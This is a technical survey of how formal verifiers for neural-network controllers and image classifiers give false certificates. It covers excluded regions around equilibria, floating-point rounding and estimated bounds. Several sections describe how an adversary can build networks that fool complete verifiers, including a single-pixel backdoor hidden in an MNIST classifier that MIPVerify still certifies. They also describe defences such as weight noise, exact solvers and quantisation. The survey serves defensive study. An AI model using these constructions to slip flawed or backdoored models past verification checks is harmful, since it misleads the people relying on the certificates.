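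An approximate answer can appear to prove a false claim. Let p(x) = x² − 2x + 1 − 10⁻⁹. Since p(1) = −10⁻⁹, p is not a sum of squares. But with z = (1, x), a solver might return the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which has no negative eigenvalues and corresponds to (x − 1)². This polynomial differs from p only by 10⁻⁹ in the constant term, and a numerical solver would normally treat the two as equal.

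The fix is again to require a margin. The mismatch between p and zᵀQz equals zᵀEz for some small matrix E. If the smallest eigenvalue of Q is larger than the size of E, then Q + E has no negative eigenvalues, and p is a sum of squares. In the example, the smallest eigenvalue of Q is 0, which leaves no room for error.

Chang and colleagues write that numerical sensitivity makes it very hard for these methods to find solutions that fully satisfy the Lyapunov conditions. Of the polynomial functions in their examples, only the pendulum's passed dReal's full check. The others may still satisfy the conditions, because a failed check in dReal can be a false alarm. Only a state at which V′ is clearly positive would rule one out.

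For the pendulum, Chang and colleagues plot trajectories that start inside the polynomial's region of attraction and leave it, which should be impossible for a valid certificate. If dReal's check was correct, the trajectories must have run under a different controller, or the plotted region must differ from the one the proof covers.

### Leaving out a ball around the equilibrium

Chang and colleagues avoid dReal's false alarms near the equilibrium by excluding a ball of radius √ε around it from the check. They search for violations only at states where the sum of the squared coordinates is at least ε. They call ε a bound on tolerable numerical error and argue that the states inside the ball correspond to physically insignificant disturbances.

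The ball can contain an instability. Consider

x′ = x(0.05² − x²).

Close to 0, the factor in brackets is positive, so the state moves away from the equilibrium and the equilibrium is unstable. Trajectories from either side settle at 0.05 or −0.05 instead. Now take V = x², which gives

V′ = 2x²(0.05² − x²).

V′ is negative whenever |x| is above 0.05, and at |x| = 0.1 it is −0.00015. A check restricted to |x| ≥ 0.1 therefore passes, even with no rounding error, no tolerance and a V of sensible size.

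A decrease margin doesn't help, because V′ ≤ −κx² still holds for every |x| ≥ 0.1 if κ is at most 0.015. Wei and colleagues use a decrease margin and a V that cannot be flat, but they also tell dReal to ignore a ball of small radius ζ around the equilibrium. They then write that the condition is certified on the whole set V ≤ c, although dReal checked only the part outside the ball. The example shows that the condition can hold there and still fail inside the ball.

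Such a check does prove that trajectories end up near the equilibrium. Suppose the conditions hold everywhere in the region at distance r or more from the equilibrium. Let b be the largest value of V inside the ball of radius r, and let β be a level above b such that the set V ≤ β lies inside the region. Any state in this set where V exceeds b is outside the ball, so V is falling there. Every trajectory that starts in the set therefore reaches the smaller set V ≤ b′ in finite time, for any b′ between b and β, and never leaves it. In the example b = 0.01, so for any distance greater than 0.1, trajectories eventually come within that distance of the equilibrium and stay there, which can happen even if the equilibrium is unstable.

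With several state variables, the radius of the ball alone is a poor measure of what the proof leaves out, because the set where trajectories end up can be much larger than the ball. Let V = x₁² + 100x₂² and let the ball have radius r = 0.1. The largest value of V in the ball is 1, at x₂ = 0.1, and the set V ≤ 1 extends to x₁ = 1, ten times farther than the ball. If that set reaches outside the checked region, the argument gives no guarantee.

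Chang and colleagues trained with ε = 0.25, then rechecked the results with smaller values. The table gives the radii that follow from their definition.

| System | Radius of the region | Radius left out in training | Radius left out in the final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Path following | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Two-link robot | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

For the robot, the ball left out in training fills the entire region, so the proof depends entirely on the final check. The pseudocode instead uses ε itself as the radius, which would make the balls smaller, with radii of 0.25 in training and between 0.01 and 0.04 at the end.

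Whether these balls matter depends on what the engineer needs. A radius of 0.2 for the pendulum allows an angle of about 11 degrees, if the angle is in radians, which is significant for a machine that is supposed to stand upright. But an engineer who only wants the pendulum to stay roughly upright may be satisfied with the weaker property. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (El Mabsout, 2022) suggests that the solver's check may not change how often real systems fail, because every model differs from the machine it describes. It also mentions a theory of "almost Lyapunov functions", in which a system can be stable even though the conditions fail in some places. Neither point turns the restricted check into a proof of asymptotic stability, and the theory has its own conditions that someone would have to verify.

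### Proving the part next to the equilibrium

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions*, point out that Chang and colleagues and a successor from 2022 both left out a region around the equilibrium. They show how to cover it by proving stability there with a simple function and using the neural network only farther out.

Near the equilibrium, most systems behave almost like a linear one. Write

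x′ = Ax + g(x),

where A is the matrix of derivatives of f at 0 and g is the remainder, which shrinks faster than x. For a linear system, engineers can find a Lyapunov function by solving an equation. They choose a matrix Q, such as the identity matrix, and solve

PA + AᵀP = −Q

for P. If the linear part is stable, P has only positive eigenvalues, and V_P = xᵀPx is a Lyapunov function for it. For the full system,

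V_P′ = −xᵀQx + 2xᵀPg(x).

When Q is the identity, the first term is −‖x‖², so it is enough to show that the second term is at most r‖x‖² for some r below 1.

Given directly to dReal, this condition fails for the familiar reason that both sides are zero at the equilibrium. Liu and colleagues remove the zero. By the mean value theorem, g(x) is at most ‖x‖ times the largest size of its derivative matrix, Dg, on the line from 0 to x. They apply this to Pg and divide both sides by ‖x‖², and the condition becomes

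2‖P·Dg(x)‖ ≤ r

throughout the set xᵀPx ≤ c. At the equilibrium the left side is 0 and the right side is r, so the new condition holds there with room to spare, and an interval solver can confirm it.

For one example, the reversed Van der Pol oscillator, the equations are

x₁′ = −x₂, x₂′ = x₁ − (1 − x₁²)x₂.

The matrix P has rows (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1). With r = 0.9999, Liu and colleagues verified the condition for c = 0.29. The condition can be checked almost by hand. Its left side is about 2.24·|x₁|·√(4x₂² + x₁²), which is at most about 0.97 in that ellipse.

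The second step joins the ellipse to the neural function W. The solver has to prove two statements, for levels c₁ < c₂ and a small positive ε:

- wherever W is between c₁ and c₂, W′ ≤ −ε,
- wherever W ≤ c₁, the state lies in the ellipse xᵀPx ≤ c.

The set W ≤ c₂ must also stay clear of the edge of the region. Along a trajectory that starts in this set, W falls by at least ε per unit of time, so the trajectory enters the ellipse within time (c₂ − c₁)/ε, and V_P guarantees that it converges from there. W need not satisfy any condition near the equilibrium, and every comparison in the proof has a nonzero margin.

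The method rejects the earlier unstable example because P is negative. The derivative of x(0.05² − x²) at 0 is 0.0025, so with Q = 1 the equation 2 × 0.0025 × P = −1 gives P = −200. The method is sound but incomplete, so it can also fail on stable systems. For x′ = −x³, the derivative at 0 is zero and the equation has no solution, although V = x² is a valid Lyapunov function.

It also needn't make the certified regions small. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2023) used it to certify 95.6% of the true domain of attraction of the Van der Pol oscillator, compared with 94.2% for a degree-six polynomial. For a stiffer version of the oscillator, the figures were 85.1% and 70.9%. For a standard pendulum benchmark with fixed linear gains, dReal confirmed within a millisecond that the condition on P·Dg holds for all states. A quadratic function therefore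 proves, without a neural network, that this pendulum is stable from every starting state.

Hu and colleagues use a related argument inside the training loop. dReal checks everything outside a ball of radius σ. They then calculate A for the trained controller and train the controller further if A is unstable. If A is stable, they find a matrix P and use an upper bound on the system's second derivatives to calculate the zone where the quadratic proof holds. The larger these derivatives are, the faster the system departs from its linear approximation and the smaller the zone. If the zone doesn't cover the ball, training resumes.

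Hu and colleagues estimate the bound on the second derivatives by evaluating them at densely sampled states in the ball and taking the largest value, which does not prove the bound. The sampled maximum can be lower than the true maximum but never higher, so the zone may come out too large. A single tanh unit can cause this. The second derivative of tanh(wx) reaches about 0.77w², but only in a strip about 1/w wide. With w = 1,000, the peak is about 770,000 and the strip is about 0.001 wide, which samples in several dimensions can easily miss. Training may never produce such a weight, and an interval bound on the second derivatives would close the gap. Without that bound, the loop's stopping test relies on a quantity that can be wrong in the unsafe direction.

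### Larger networks and other solvers

Interval solvers limit the size of the networks. In one experiment in *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions*, Liu and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of ten units in about six minutes, but dReal needed more than 14 hours to verify it. Wei and colleagues could run dReal only on a simplified version of their problem, because the solver could not handle enough parameters. For their other systems, they relied on the training result and simulations instead of a solver's proof.

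Engineers therefore turned to other verifiers. Liu and colleagues describe work that builds V from ReLU networks, or a close variant, and verifies it with mixed-integer programming, using the encoding of on and off units from the first section. This also takes a lot of computation. El Mabsout cites a computation of this general kind by Dai and colleagues in 2021 that took three days on a powerful processor.

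The direction of the error depends on the solver. dReal's δ leads only to false alarms, but an optimiser that maximises V′ and accepts any result below a feasibility tolerance can accept invalid certificates, and it would accept the flat V from earlier. Fast linear bounds on graphics processors have the same problem if the user subtracts a tolerance from them. Proofs from these tools depend on the scale of V and the size of the decrease margin, so a certificate that omits them is hard to interpret.

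Floating-point rounding adds another ball around the equilibrium where V cannot be computed reliably. Hu and colleagues, like others, guarantee V(0) = 0 by subtracting the network's output at 0 from its output at x. If the output at 0 is about 1, the subtraction can be off by about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision. When V is close to x², this error exceeds V within about 0.00024 of the equilibrium. In double precision the distance is about 10⁻⁸. dReal's intervals allow for rounding, so rounding only causes more false alarms there. A verifier that ignores rounding can get the sign of V wrong inside the ball, even if the user specified no excluded region.

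### Testing published controllers

The flat V and the unstable equilibrium inside the ball were picked by hand to defeat a check, so, like an adversary's weights, they give no estimate of how often training ends in a soundness gap. The published experiments start from conditions that make a false certificate less likely. Chang and colleagues initialise the controller with LQR, Wei and colleagues keep an LQR controller as a fixed part of theirs, and both Wei's and Hu's groups first train V to imitate a quadratic function. Training can still move away from such a start, because the trainable weights affect A and the shape of V.

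Certificates with an excluded ball can be tested without the verifier. Anyone with the weights of a published controller can calculate A at the equilibrium and find its eigenvalues, which takes a fraction of a second for networks of this size. An eigenvalue with a positive real part would prove that the equilibrium is unstable and that a claim of asymptotic stability is false. If the controller came from an ordinary training run, this would be direct evidence that training can end in a soundness gap. If all eigenvalues had negative real parts, that would prove only that the equilibrium itself is stable, and the states between it and the edge of the ball would still need a proof.

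## Rounding errors that defeated complete verifiers, 2020 to 2021

Attacks give a lower bound on a classifier's error rate under perturbation, and relaxations give an upper bound. Researchers expected complete verifiers to close the gap, so Tjeng and colleagues presented their 4.38% error rate for an MNIST classifier as exact. They mentioned numerical problems only briefly, saying that setting tiny weights to zero might reduce those caused by a wide range of coefficients.

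Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) had already found, in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, that rounding led Reluplex to report adversarial examples that were not real. Such false alarms do little damage, because anyone can check them by running the network on the reported input. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020) removed most of the weights from small image classifiers and found that MIPVerify, the tool built by Tjeng and colleagues, sometimes returned "Not a Number", the code for an undefined calculation. MIPVerify's developers confirmed that Gurobi, the commercial optimiser it uses, was having numerical problems with the sparse matrices.

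Marabou, a solver in the same family as Reluplex, sometimes stopped immediately and reported that no adversarial example existed. For some queries, an attack had already found one, and on those this answer would be a false proof. Guidotti and colleagues counted all such runs as time-outs. Nobody had yet tried to produce false proofs on purpose.

### A search on a fixed network

Jia and Rinard first considered an attacker who could not alter the network. They trained one small convolutional network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, using adversarial training and an extra loss that speeds up verification. MIPVerify certified 94.63% of the MNIST images at ε = 0.1 and 44.73% of the CIFAR-10 images at ε = 2/255. The attacker had to find an image that the verifier certified and an altered version, inside the permitted region, that the network classified differently when run.

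The first of the search's three steps dims a certified image by multiplying every pixel by a number α between 0 and 1. The verifier accepts the image at α = 1 and rejects it at some lower α. Repeatedly halving the interval between these values gives two brightness levels less than 10⁻⁷ apart, one accepted and one rejected. The true margin m at the accepted brightness is then barely above zero.

Next, Jia and Rinard look for the input with the lowest score difference in the region around this dimmed image. The verifier returns no input when it accepts, so they have it check a stricter condition, that the score difference always exceeds some small τ. They adjust τ until the verifier accepts one value and rejects another that is less than 10⁻⁷ higher. The rejection comes with an input whose score difference is almost the lowest in the region.

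The last step changes small patches of this input at random, by at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel, and keeps every change that lowers the score difference on the running network. Single-precision numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so each change moves a pixel value in that range by only a few steps. Changes this small would hardly affect the output in exact arithmetic, but in a real network they alter the rounding errors, which makes the output jump erratically even when no ReLU unit switches on or off. After up to 1,000 rounds, one of these jumps may make the score difference negative.

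Jia and Rinard ran the search on 32 images from each dataset, using each of five PyTorch implementations of the convolutional layers. It succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases.

| Implementation | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR-10, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
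| Graphics card, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method computes convolutions faster but with larger rounding errors, and it was the easiest to exploit. The same dimmed image can fail on several implementations, so the 82 cases involve fewer than 82 certificates. Based on the Winograd row alone, at least 32 of the 64 certificates were false for some implementation.

The search over inputs deliberately moved each image to the edge of what the verifier accepts, where few images would lie by chance, so 82 out of 320 is not an error rate for the verifier. The count also doesn't measure how many borderline images are safe, because many failures came from verifier time-outs that left the second step unfinished.

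A verifier with exact arithmetic would not have stopped the search. Jia and Rinard prove that if a continuous network is robust somewhere and doesn't give every input the same class, then some inputs have a positive but arbitrarily small margin in exact arithmetic. An exact verifier must accept these inputs, since the property holds for the idealised network. The network as it actually runs can still misclassify one of them if its rounding errors exceed the margin.

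### Why the looser verifier held out

Jia and Rinard also tried CROWN, the incomplete verifier whose linear bounds appeared in the paradox of certified training. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and none of the dimmed ones. On an ordinary image, the margin is large enough to cover the looseness of CROWN's bound, but on a dimmed image the margin is close to zero, so slight looseness makes C negative. This looseness prevents CROWN from certifying three of the original images, but it also protects CROWN from rounding errors because they are thousands of times smaller than the looseness.

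Someone who chooses the weights can remove that protection. Jia and Rinard built a network with random weights and set its biases so that, for every input in the region, all the early ReLU units are on and one final unit u is off. Each ReLU is then linear over the region, so a linear relaxation of the network has no looseness. The two class scores are u, which should always be 0, and the constant 10⁻⁷. CROWN correctly derives that u stays off and accepts the network.

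The bias of u is set so that u is exactly at the threshold of switching on at the worst input. Verifiers like CROWN save time by merging layers whose units are always on, but the running network computes those layers one by one and so rounds differently. On all five implementations, a longer random search found inputs where u exceeds 10⁻⁷.

An adversary chooses the weights in this construction. It shows that a verifier's looseness does not protect against someone who submits a network for approval, but it gives no reason to expect training to produce such weights.

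### Networks built to mislead the solver

In Jia and Rinard's first attack, the verifier is wrong by a tiny margin, but Zombori and colleagues built networks on which it is wrong by a wide one. They relied on the rounding effect shown earlier with 2²⁴, in which ω + 1 − ω comes out as 0 unless the computer adds the 1 last. In double precision, ω = 10¹⁷ is large enough to cause this.

Their simplest network takes one number x between 0 and 1 and has three hidden units in a row:

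a = relu(x − 0.5), b = relu(1 − 3a), g = relu(ω·b − ω + 1).

For x up to 0.5, a is 0 and b is 1, so g is ω − ω + 1 = 1. For larger x, b falls below 1, and multiplying by ω turns even a tiny shortfall into a large negative number, so g is 0. The first class score is g, and the second is 1 when g is 0 and at most 0 when g is 1. The network therefore assigns the lower half of the inputs to one class and the upper half to the other.

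If the solver loses the 1, it computes g = 0 everywhere and finds only the second class. Zombori and colleagues asked MIPVerify whether all inputs between 0 and 1 have the same class as x = 0.75. They tried 17 values of ω, from 2⁵⁴ to 2⁷⁰, and 500 values in place of the −3, with three solvers. All three accepted all 8,500 networks. The true margin is −1 or lower and the solver computes a margin of 1, so the verifier's error s is at least 2, far larger than the tiny fractions that the search on a fixed network exploited.

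The running network computes the right answer throughout because it adds the bias last. Whoever submits a network for approval can choose this order, since a verifier normally receives the weights but not the order of additions. The order in which a commercial solver adds terms depends on heuristics that its makers keep secret. Zombori and colleagues conjecture that any fixed order could be exploited in a similar way.

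A weight of 10¹⁷ would look suspicious to anyone inspecting the network, so they also spread ω over 20 or 50 layers. For ω = 2⁵⁴, the typical weight is then about 6.5 or 2.1, respectively. These networks misled all three solvers in 92% to 99% of the tests at ω = 2⁵⁴ and in every test with a larger ω.

They then added the construction as a switch to the MNIST classifier for which Tjeng and colleagues had reported a 4.38% error rate under attack. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the altered network shifts its answer by one digit, so that a three becomes a four. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, so test accuracy stays at 98.11%. An attacker allowed to change each pixel by 0.1 can always activate the switch, which makes the true error rate under attack 100%, but MIPVerify again reported 4.38%.

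Ordinary attacks were better than formal verification at finding this backdoor. One standard attack succeeded on more than 30% of the images and another on more than 90%. When the trigger was a nine-pixel pattern instead of a single pixel, both success rates fell below 3%, the rate on the unaltered network.

Zombori and colleagues also ran quick trials on other verifiers, without tuning them. Neurify classified all 1,000 images tested as safe, though infinite and undefined values among its bounds suggest a software fault. Nnenum did the same for 180 of 980 images and RefinePoly for 33. RefinePoly combines a mixed-integer solver with DeepPoly, a method whose designers claim that it accounts for rounding. ReluVal, by Wang, Pei and colleagues, was not misled by the simple network but could not process the convolutional one. It rounds every interval outward by a fixed amount, and Zombori and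 colleagues suspect that an attack could be designed to exploit this.

In all of these cases, an adversary again chose the weights. The cases show that a complete verifier's error can be as large as the scores.

### Noise on the weights as a defence

The trick needs two enormous weights that cancel exactly, so Zombori and colleagues propose randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion before verification. With ω = 2⁵⁴, the two large terms then differ by about ten million, and the 1 no longer affects the outcome. Half the time the difference is negative, so g is always 0 and the backdoor doesn't work. In the other half, g is large for inputs that trip the switch, so the backdoor still works but the verifier can detect it.

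On the simple and disguised networks that still worked after the noise, the verifier found the true behaviour every time. On the MNIST network with a working backdoor, it revealed the problem for 98.3% of the test images. With larger noise, this fell to 91.03% at one part in a million and 75.85% at one part in a thousand. The noise has an even chance of disabling the backdoor in any one trial, so the paper suggests repeating the test with fresh noise. The chance that ten trials all disable it is about one in a thousand. Alternatively, the inspector can approve the perturbed network instead of the original, and then it doesn't matter if the noise disabled the backdoor.

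The defence covers this trick, and its inventors expect other tricks. It adds noise to disturb a calculation that the verifier gets wrong. If the verifier calculates correctly and the running network does not, there is no verifier error for the noise to expose.

In the same experiment, Zombori and colleagues also perturbed the original MNIST classifier, without the backdoor, by one part in a million or less. Wong and Kolter had trained this classifier against their own bound. MIPVerify's answer stayed the same for every test image, so its certificates did not depend on the exact cancellations that the attack needs. This is weak evidence that ordinary training doesn't produce weights that rely on such cancellations, since it comes from one network and MIPVerify is not the verifier that network was trained against.

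### Verifying with a safety margin

An obvious fix is to verify a slightly stronger property than the one claimed. An engineer could verify at ε = 0.1 but claim robustness only at 0.09999, or accept only when C exceeds some threshold θ. Since C = m + s, where m is the true margin and s is the error, C can exceed θ when m is zero or below only if s exceeds θ. The threshold therefore prevents every false acceptance, provided that the error never exceeds θ on any network the verifier might be given.

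A threshold on the score difference may work well for networks from ordinary training. The largest positive score difference that Jia and Rinard's random changes pushed below zero was 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, so a threshold of 0.001 would probably have blocked most of their 82 cases.

Jia and Rinard reject the repair because nobody has shown how large s can be, and because a network can rescale its own outputs. In their constructed network the scores differ by 10⁻⁷, which a threshold of 0.001 would reject. Adding a layer that multiplies both scores by 10⁷ raises the difference to 1, which passes. The rounding error grows by the same factor, so the attack still works. The large constant can be hidden by using seven layers that each multiply by ten. Enlarging the region fails against the simple network of Zombori and colleagues because the original query already covered every valid input.

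*Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (2024) used exact fractions to re-examine the decisions of SCIP, an open-source optimiser. The overwhelming majority were correct, even on problems chosen for numerical difficulty. But SCIP sometimes accepted a solution with a slight violation and used it to discard a branch that it should have searched. Tightening the tolerance removed only some of these mistakes. The test problems were general optimisation problems, and the finding that SCIP is reliable applies to well-behaved data, which an adversary has no reason to supply.

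Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, shows both sides of the argument on one type of certifier. It uses a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how much a score difference can change per unit of change in the input, and accepts an image if

score difference at x > L·ε.

L overestimates the network's sensitivity, so the test has some margin for error. Murray searched for images that refuted certificates on three trained networks at their usual radii and found none. He then added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and adjusted the output biases to cancel it. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing and leaves L the same. But single-precision numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding removes much of the signal. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier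 accepted 9,549 of the 10,000. At least 24 of those certificates were false. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and 370 on CIFAR-10.

The safety margin survives in Murray's repair, but he computes it for each network. In essence the test becomes

score difference at x > L·ε + D,

where D is a proven bound on how far rounding can move the result anywhere in the region. A network with inflated biases gets a large D and loses its certificates. Rescaling the outputs gains nothing, because D grows with them. The extra demand cost few certificates on any model except the CIFAR-10 one, where measurements in double precision recovered most of the loss. The method covers networks of fully connected layers with activations such as ReLU that add no rounding of their own, on machines that follow the standard rounding rules.

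### Exact solvers

Jia and Rinard discuss three more thorough remedies. The first is to solve the mixed-integer problem in exact fractions. They thought this would probably be too slow, and that the bounds on each unit, which MIPVerify computes before it calls the solver, would also have to be exact. They added that the result would hold only for a network that itself runs in exact arithmetic, and they knew of no deep learning library that offered this.

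Exact solvers have since become easier to obtain. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) describes the first release of SCIP that can solve mixed-integer linear problems without tolerances or rounding error. This release combines fast and exact arithmetic, and it can write out a proof of its answer for an independent program to check. Almost all other available solvers still depend on floating-point numbers and tolerances.

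Checking such a proof is much easier than finding it. Suppose a solver reports that no x satisfies both x ≥ 2/3 and −3x ≥ −1. Multiplying the first inequality by 3 and adding the second gives 0 ≥ 1, which is impossible. The multipliers 3 and 1 are the whole proof, and checking them takes only multiplication and addition of fractions. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proposes a neural network verifier based on this principle. A fast solver may use any arithmetic, but it must supply multipliers for each discarded branch, and an exact checker must confirm them. The work of checking one set of multipliers grows only in proportion to the size of the constraints and of the fractions. The paper gives a worked example but no performance results.

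A checker that works in exact fractions would catch the networks of Zombori and colleagues, because it never rounds away the 1. It would not prevent the errors found by Jia and Rinard's search, because the network can still give a wrong output when it runs even if the proof is correct. Murray's results confirm this limit, since the certifier he refuted is formally verified and already computes in exact fractions.

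### Directed rounding

The second remedy is to keep floating-point arithmetic but round every bound outward, as some incomplete verifiers already did. Jia and Rinard consider this more practical than exact solving. It also allows a verifier to cover the network as it actually runs, if the intervals are wide enough to contain the network's own rounding errors. The required width depends on the implementation, so switching to a faster convolution method or a shorter number format can invalidate the guarantee. Jia and Rinard ask developers of such verifiers to state which implementations their results cover.

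In 2026 there were still few tools to choose from. Murray knows of only one other public verifier, ERAN, that accounts for floating-point rounding in networks as large as his. In single precision, ERAN's GPU version certified almost nothing on four of his five image models, because its allowance for rounding was mostly larger than the margins. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, by Tsao and Talbot, still describes the gap between soundness in theory and in floating-point practice as significant.

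Verifying the network's program code, operation by operation, would avoid an allowance for rounding error, but it is slow. ESBMC, one of the general-purpose tools tested in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, at its best settled 162 of the 912 problems with no wrong answers. It ran out of time on 539 and out of memory on 211.

### Quantised networks

The third remedy is to quantise the network, so that every activation is a multiple of some number p and every weight is a multiple of q. Every exact sum of their products is then a multiple of pq. If the computer's total is off by less than half of pq, rounding it to the nearest multiple of pq recovers the exact value, whatever the order of additions. With p and q both 1/256, this removes any error below about 7.6 × 10⁻⁶. Binarised networks are the extreme case, with only two values allowed, and Jia and Rinard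 note that sound and complete verification already existed for them. Methods for training and verifying other quantised networks were much less developed than those for ordinary networks.

Mistry, Saha and Biswas later translated networks that run in integer arithmetic into mixed-integer problems in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*. Their encoding reproduces the computation bit by bit, so the constraints describe the deployed network rather than an idealised version. A solver that uses floating-point numbers and tolerances can still make a mistake on an exact description, as it did with ω + 1 − ω. Pairing a quantised network with an exact solver would close both gaps, since the network and the proof would then concern the same integers. It is an open question how large a network could be before this became too slow.

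## Bounds that were not bounds, and tests that exposed them, 2021 to 2026

Even with exact arithmetic, a verifier can compute a bound that lies on the wrong side of the true margin, either because its method only estimates the bound or because its code has a bug. These errors can be much larger than rounding errors, and they can affect ordinary networks as well as those an adversary has built.

### Straight lines around a curve

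α,β-CROWN, a successor to CROWN that won the verification competition in 2025 and 2026, computes its bounds with straight lines. For each activation function, it uses one line that stays below the graph over the unit's possible inputs and one that stays above it. If the input z of a ReLU unit lies between a negative l and a positive u, suitable lines are

a·z ≤ relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where a is any slope from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, as in Wong and Kolter's triangle. The lower line is valid because a·z is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

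The verifier finds a lower bound on the output by working backwards through the network. The output is a weighted sum of the last hidden units, so the verifier replaces each unit that has a positive weight with its lower line and each unit that has a negative weight with its upper line. This leaves a weighted sum of units one layer earlier. The verifier repeats the step until only the network's inputs remain. The lower bound is then the minimum of a linear function over a box of inputs, which is easy to calculate.

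α,β-CROWN tightens these bounds by gradient ascent, according to its developers' description, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce. For ReLU units, it adjusts the slopes a of the lower bounding lines, which is safe as long as the program keeps every slope between 0 and 1. Suppose the output is relu(z) − 2z and z ranges over [−1, 1]. The true minimum is −1, at z = 1. With the lower line a·z, the bound is a − 2, so the best permitted slope, a = 1, gives exactly −1. If a bug let the slope rise further, gradient ascent would raise it to a = 2 and the bound to 0. That bound is unsound because it is above the true minimum, and the optimiser would have reached it without any change to the network's weights.

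A smooth activation such as tanh needs more care, because it curves upward for negative inputs and downward for positive ones. On a range of positive inputs, the line joining the ends of the graph lies below the curve, and a tangent lies above it. If the range includes zero, a valid upper line starts at the left end of the graph and touches the curve at a point to the right of zero. If that point is beyond the range, the line joining the two ends is valid instead.

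A programmer who reused the ReLU recipe for tanh could therefore put a line on the wrong side. For z between 0 and 2, the line joining the ends is 0.482z. As an upper bound it is false, since tanh(1) is about 0.762. Let the output be

0.5z − tanh(z) + 0.1.

The output's true minimum is about −0.17, near z = 0.88. With the false upper line, the output appears to be at least 0.018z + 0.1, so C = 0.1 and the verifier accepts. With the tangent at z = 1, C is −0.24, a loose but sound bound.

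Later layers can enlarge the error. Suppose the next unit is

p = relu(tanh(z) − 0.5z − 0.1).

According to the false bound, the input to this ReLU never exceeds −0.1, so the verifier treats its output p as always 0, although p can reach 0.17. If the final output is 1 − 10p, the verifier computes a minimum of 1, but the true minimum is −0.66. Every step after the misplaced line is correct for the range it receives, but that range is wrong. A later bound might still be true if looseness elsewhere outweighs the error, but it is no longer guaranteed.

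Running the network can expose a mistake like this. ACT, another tool in the 2026 competition, samples inputs, runs the network on them and checks that the results agree with its computed bounds. In the tanh example, an input with z near 1 would reveal the misplaced line, but a line that crosses the curve only in a very narrow range could pass the check.

### Training on an estimate from below

In 2021, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced a method for training globally robust networks. It relies on a quantity that can err on the unsafe side even when the code is correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, describe how the method works and where it goes wrong.

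The method measures the distance between two inputs as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. It then applies the same Lipschitz test as the certifier that Murray refuted, with a constant L for each pair of classes. If the network predicts class t at x, the certifier accepts when, for every other class i,

score of t − score of i > L·ε.

A change of size ε can reduce the difference by at most L·ε, so class t stays ahead. L depends only on the weights, so the certifier can compute it once and use it for every input. In the implementation by Tobler and colleagues, certifying one output takes about 8 milliseconds, whatever the size of the network.

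L is a product with one factor per layer. For every layer but the last, the factor is the operator norm of the layer's matrix, which is the most the matrix can multiply a vector's length. A ReLU never moves two values farther apart, so the distance between two inputs can grow through these layers by at most a factor equal to the product of their norms. The last factor is the length of the difference between the two rows of the final matrix that produce the two scores.

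Leino and colleagues build the check into the network during training. They add an extra class, meaning "not robust", whose score is the highest value of

score of i + L·ε

over the classes other than t. If the extra class wins, the network does not certify its answer. Training penalises the extra class like any other wrong answer, so the weights change to increase the lead of the correct class and to reduce the estimate of L.

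No simple formula gives the operator norm of a large matrix M, so the implementation estimates it by power iteration. It starts with a random vector v and repeatedly multiplies it by M and then by the transpose of M, which turns v toward the direction that M stretches most. The estimate is the length of Mv divided by the length of v. The operator norm is the largest value this ratio can take for any vector, so the estimate is at most the norm and usually below it.

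The matrix M = diag(2, 1) has norm 2. If the iteration starts at (0.01, 1), each multiplication by M doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged.

| Multiplications | Vector | Estimate of the norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.01, 1) | 1.00 |
| 5 | (0.32, 1) | 1.13 |
| 10 | (10.24, 1) | 1.99 |

The certified radius is the score difference divided by L. If the difference is 1 and this matrix supplies the only factor in L, the correct radius is 0.5. The certifier would claim nearly twice that after one or two multiplications, and 0.88 after five. From the starting point (0, 1), the first coordinate would stay at zero and the estimate would never rise above 1. Shortfalls also multiply across layers, so if the estimates for eight layers are each 1% too low, L is nearly 8% too low.

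Other networks with a limited Lipschitz constant can have the same problem. Brau and colleagues describe a design that divides each layer's weights by a power-iteration estimate of their norm, to bring the norm to 1. With the estimate of 1.13, the matrix above would end up with a norm of 1.77. Another design adds a penalty to the training loss that pushes each matrix's norm toward 1. The norm only gets close to 1, so a certificate that assumes it is exactly 1 may be false.

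An iteration can also err on the safe side. Some of the designs that Brau and colleagues cover repeatedly replace each stretch factor σ of a matrix with

1.5σ − 0.5σ³.

Starting from 0.5, this gives 0.69, 0.87 and 0.98, approaching 1 without exceeding it. If the program stops early, the layer stretches its input less than the certificate assumes, so the network loses some performance but the certificate remains valid.

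### Three flaws in one certifier

Tobler and colleagues also examined the code that Leino and colleagues had published, and found three flaws that someone could exploit.

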